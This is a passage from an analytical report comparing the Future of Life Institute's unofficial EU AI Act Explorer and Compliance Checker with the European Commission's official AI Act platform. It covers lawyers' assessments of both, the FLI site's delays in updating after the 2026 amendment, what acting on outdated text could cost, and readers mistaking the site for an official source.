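The FLI Explorer was online by February 2024. The Commission opened its platform about 20 months later, on 8 October 2025. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (European Commission, 2025) described three tools: an AI Act Explorer, a Compliance Checker and a form for sending questions to the Service Desk, a team of experts. The platform was at first available in English, French and German, and the Commission promised all 24 official languages for early 2026.

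Two of these tools have the same names as FLI's. The Commission would have had to build a platform even if FLI had never existed, because Article 62 of the Act requires the AI Office to maintain "a single information platform providing easy to use information", as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. The platform was early, since Article 62 did not apply until August 2026, according to the law firm RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* (2026).

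But the passage Reed Smith quotes does not mention an Explorer or a Checker, so it doesn't explain why the Commission chose the same two tools and names as FLI. Commission staff had probably seen FLI's versions, since they are easy to find by searching for the Act, but both names are also fairly obvious descriptions of what the tools do. The launch announcement does not mention FLI, and the Commission does not appear to have commented on the resemblance.

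Lawyers who tried the official tools found them useful but limited. The most detailed test is *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), by the American law firm ZwillGen. The firm's lawyers liked that the official Checker leads users who understand their own system to the exact articles that probably apply. Users who are less sure get little help, because they must say whether they are a provider or a deployer, and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system built on one. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions.

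ZwillGen also tested the question about whether a product is an AI system. The official Checker lists five parts of the legal definition, and when the lawyers ticked only three, it classed their product as outside the Act. A cautious company might tick all five and take on duties the Act doesn't impose on it, while a less cautious one could untick a box and be classed as outside the Act. The pop-up explanations mostly repeat the law. FLI's questionnaire leaves the same judgement to the user, so this is no reason to prefer either tool. ZwillGen advised treating the official Checker as "a starting review, not a decision engine". Reed Smith also called it a helpful starting point, and gave "top marks" to whoever drafted its long disclaimer.

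The official Explorer did better, with ZwillGen praising its short summaries, lists of relevant recitals and timeline. But the firm said that older explorers unconnected to the EU had features the official one lacked, such as recitals matched to individual paragraphs and links wherever the text mentions another provision. It also wanted search results to show the passage in which a word occurs. ZwillGen did not name the older explorers, though FLI's is an obvious candidate. FLI's rebuilt Explorer now goes further by letting readers of *Article 6* see the legal definition of "AI system" without leaving the page.

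The Commission's main advantage over FLI is that it can explain how it will apply the law, whereas FLI can only predict what the authorities will do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models. The platform also carries the draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, the distinction that decides most of a company's workload. Such guidance isn't binding, but it shows what supervisors expect, according to the website about the Act run by Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks and so has an interest too.

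Companies can also send questions to the Commission's Service Desk in any official EU language, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a page by Latvia's central bank. They need an EU Login account and receive the answer by email. In January 2026 RPC cautioned that the speed and reliability of this service were still untested. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced separate channels for reporting wrongdoing. One takes complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and another lets people who work with AI providers report violations confidentially. FLI has a guide to whistleblowing under the Act, but a report sent to FLI would not start an investigation.

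In other respects the sources differ less than their legal status suggests.

| | EUR-Lex | Official platform | FLI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Carries the binding texts; its consolidated text is not binding | Not binding, but run by an enforcer of the Act | Not binding and not official |
| Languages | 24 | Three at launch; 24 promised for early 2026 | Machine translations in the old Explorer; official texts in 24 languages in the new one |
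| Navigation | Whole regulations as long documents | A page per article, with a summary and list of recitals | A page per article; the new Explorer adds built-in definitions and language comparison |
| Guidance | Little beyond the law | Commission guidelines, FAQs and a Checker | FLI's guides, newsletter and Checker |
| Questions | No advice on the Act | Written answers from the Service Desk | Feedback address only |
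| Text after the 2026 amendment | Amendment on 24 July; consolidated text by about early September | Date of update unclear | Old Explorer outdated on 27 August; new one updated by 2 October |

The languages row doesn't show that FLI's old Explorer used translations FLI itself labelled as machine-generated and unofficial, although official ones already existed for every EU language. All language versions of an EU law are equally binding, so a German reader of FLI's translation was using a worse text than the one available free on EUR-Lex. The new Explorer solves this problem. The Commission's platform also had gaps in mid-2026, when the German version of its page on high-risk guidelines was still largely in English.

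The official platform is also likely to grow. The amended Article 4, available in FLI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to use the platform to publish practical examples of how to teach staff about AI. Under another change, the AI Office must develop a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. FLI has been doing similar work voluntarily.

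### Where public bodies send businesses

Public and business organisations now direct companies to the official platform. The European Commission does so on its main page about the Act. Latvia's central bank describes all three official tools to firms, and the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce told its members about them in *The European Commission launches the AI Act Service Desk*. Neither the bank nor the chamber mentions FLI's tools. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, recommended the official Explorer and Checker again after the 2026 amendment.

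This shows which source such organisations consider proper to recommend, but it is much weaker evidence of which source people visit. A central bank would be very unlikely to send firms to a lobby group's website when the Commission has one, even if the bank's staff preferred the lobby group's.

The Commission does not appear to have published any usage figures for the official platform, which would show whether it has taken readers from FLI. FLI's count of monthly users is undated, so it can't show a change. The best clue is the Similarweb estimate for May 2026 that Tao and colleagues quoted. If that is even roughly right, FLI still had a large audience seven months after the Commission's launch. Its share of readers could still have fallen a good deal, because interest in the Act was probably rising before the August 2026 deadline.

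FLI announced its rebuilt Explorer about half a year after the official one opened, so it evidently did not regard its work as finished, although the rebuild may have started before the official opening. The two sites can also share readers. Someone might read an article on FLI's site because it came up first in a search, then send a question about it to the Commission. Monthly visits to both sites from the summer of 2025 onwards would show whether one drew visitors away from the other.

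### How accurate FLI's text has been

FLI publishes a change log for its old Explorer, which readers can use to check how carefully it has maintained the text. The first version had serious gaps, and on 26 February 2024 FLI added eleven missing articles and nine missing recitals. One of the missing articles was Article 3, which defines terms such as "AI system" and "provider", so the site briefly had no page for these definitions. On 15 February, FLI had corrected a recital error that Aleksandr Tiulkanov had explained publicly, and it credited him in the log.

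After that, FLI mostly kept up, with some delay. Parliament adopted a renumbered text on 13 March 2024. FLI renumbered its pages 29 days later and took another five days to correct the references and links between them. It posted Parliament's corrected version of 19 April after 13 days and the Official Journal text of 12 July after 12 days. These delays are reasonable for a free service, and the errors in the log are omissions and slips, none of which favours FLI's position on the law.

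The website did worse in the summer of 2026. On 27 August, 34 days after the amendment appeared in the Official Journal, the old Explorer still had the June 2024 text. Holistic AI counted 36 changed articles and six new ones, so almost a third of the 113 article pages were out of date and six were missing. FLI named the version it was using, and a banner at the top invited readers to try the new Explorer. The banner advertised languages and easier linking but contained no warning that the law had changed.

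The new Explorer was more up to date than the old one. By 29 August it contained the full Digital Omnibus as a separate document, and by 2 October at the latest its *Article 113* page had the amended dates. FLI had therefore fixed the problem, but only on a test version at a separate address, while years of links and search results pointed to the old site.

Outdated copies were common that summer. activeMind.legal, a firm that sells legal advice on the Act, also gives the old dates on its *Article 113* page. Official pages can be out of date too. In April 2026, the European Commission still stated in its FAQ that guidelines on high-risk systems "should be published in February 2026". It is unclear how soon the Commission put the amended text into its own Explorer, so the text on an official site may not be current.

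The summaries in the old Explorer need more caution than the text. An AI tool called CLaiRK generated them, the research project Digital Policy Alert supplied the results, and FLI edited them. The summary in an older copy of FLI's *Article 113*, for example, lists rules that apply six, twelve and 36 months after the law takes effect. Those dates were right for the original law, but the summary leaves out the most important one, 2 August 2026, from which most of the Act was to apply.

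### What an outdated page could cost

If the manager of the company that sells CV-screening software had looked up the deadline on FLI's old Explorer on 27 August 2026, they would have concluded that the company was already 25 days late. In the June 2024 text, the general date of 2 August 2026 covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment. But the amended Article 113 sets the date for these systems at 2 December 2027, so the company still had more than 15 months left.

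The mistake could lead the manager to take the product off the market, pay consultants to rush the paperwork, or tell customers that they were using unlawful software. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the amendment moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers could also have overestimated what the law covered. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new definition of a "safety component" no longer includes AI used only for things like convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

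Those errors make companies do too much or act too early, but missing the new bans is more dangerous. From 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to a developer who never intended this use if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

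The maker of an ordinary photo-editing app could easily fall under that rule. If its lawyer checked Article 5 in the June 2024 text, they would find nothing about intimate images, and the company might see no legal reason to add safeguards before December. Violating a ban can bring the Act's highest fines. The company would struggle to blame a website, particularly one that stated which version of the text it showed and recommended legal advice.

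The old Explorer was as usable in August as it had been in June for the two-thirds of articles that the amendment did not change. But a reader has to know which articles those are, and people who know that probably have little need for FLI's site. A plain warning at the top of the pages for amended articles would have removed most of the risk with very little effort.

### Mistaken for an official site

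Companies, organisations and residents in the EU can register a .eu address, so having one does not make FLI's website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, an official source. The EU institutions use europa.eu, and the address of the Commission's AI Act platform ends in it.

On its Checker page, FLI says that it is "in no way affiliated with the European Union", and the main Explorer page has a similar statement. But the first is in an FAQ answer and the second comes after a long table of contents, so someone who arrives from a search engine and reads one article may see neither. FLI also invites readers of the new Explorer to "read the official text", which describes the text accurately but could lead a hurried reader to think the site is official too. The shared names have made confusion more likely since October 2025, because "the AI Act Compliance Checker" can now mean either tool.

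The confusion began before the Commission launched its own tools. In *The EU’s sweeping AI law is about to take full effect*, an article on the Act's next deadline published by the technology news site Dataconomy on 21 July 2025, Çelebi (2025) wrote that the EU's efforts had culminated in "the July 18 launch of the AI Act Explorer" and described "the EU's accompanying compliance checker". FLI had offered tools with these names since at least early 2024, but the Commission did not launch its own until October 2025.

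On 18 July 2025 the Commission in fact published guidelines on general-purpose models. Çelebi most likely mistook FLI's tools for official ones and confused them with the guidelines, perhaps by relying on another news report. If so, this article comes closest to being a case of a news outlet using FLI's site, though it credits the EU. Çelebi probably didn't read much of the Explorer, since the article, like the CRS report, wrongly gives the lowest tier of fines as 1.5% of turnover.

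The hospital researchers made the same mistake when they called FLI's questionnaire official. Two cases can't show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that FLI's site gets some of its practical authority from people who think they are reading the EU's own explanation of its law. Those readers have no reason to ask whether the publisher lobbied on the law or whether the page is up to date.
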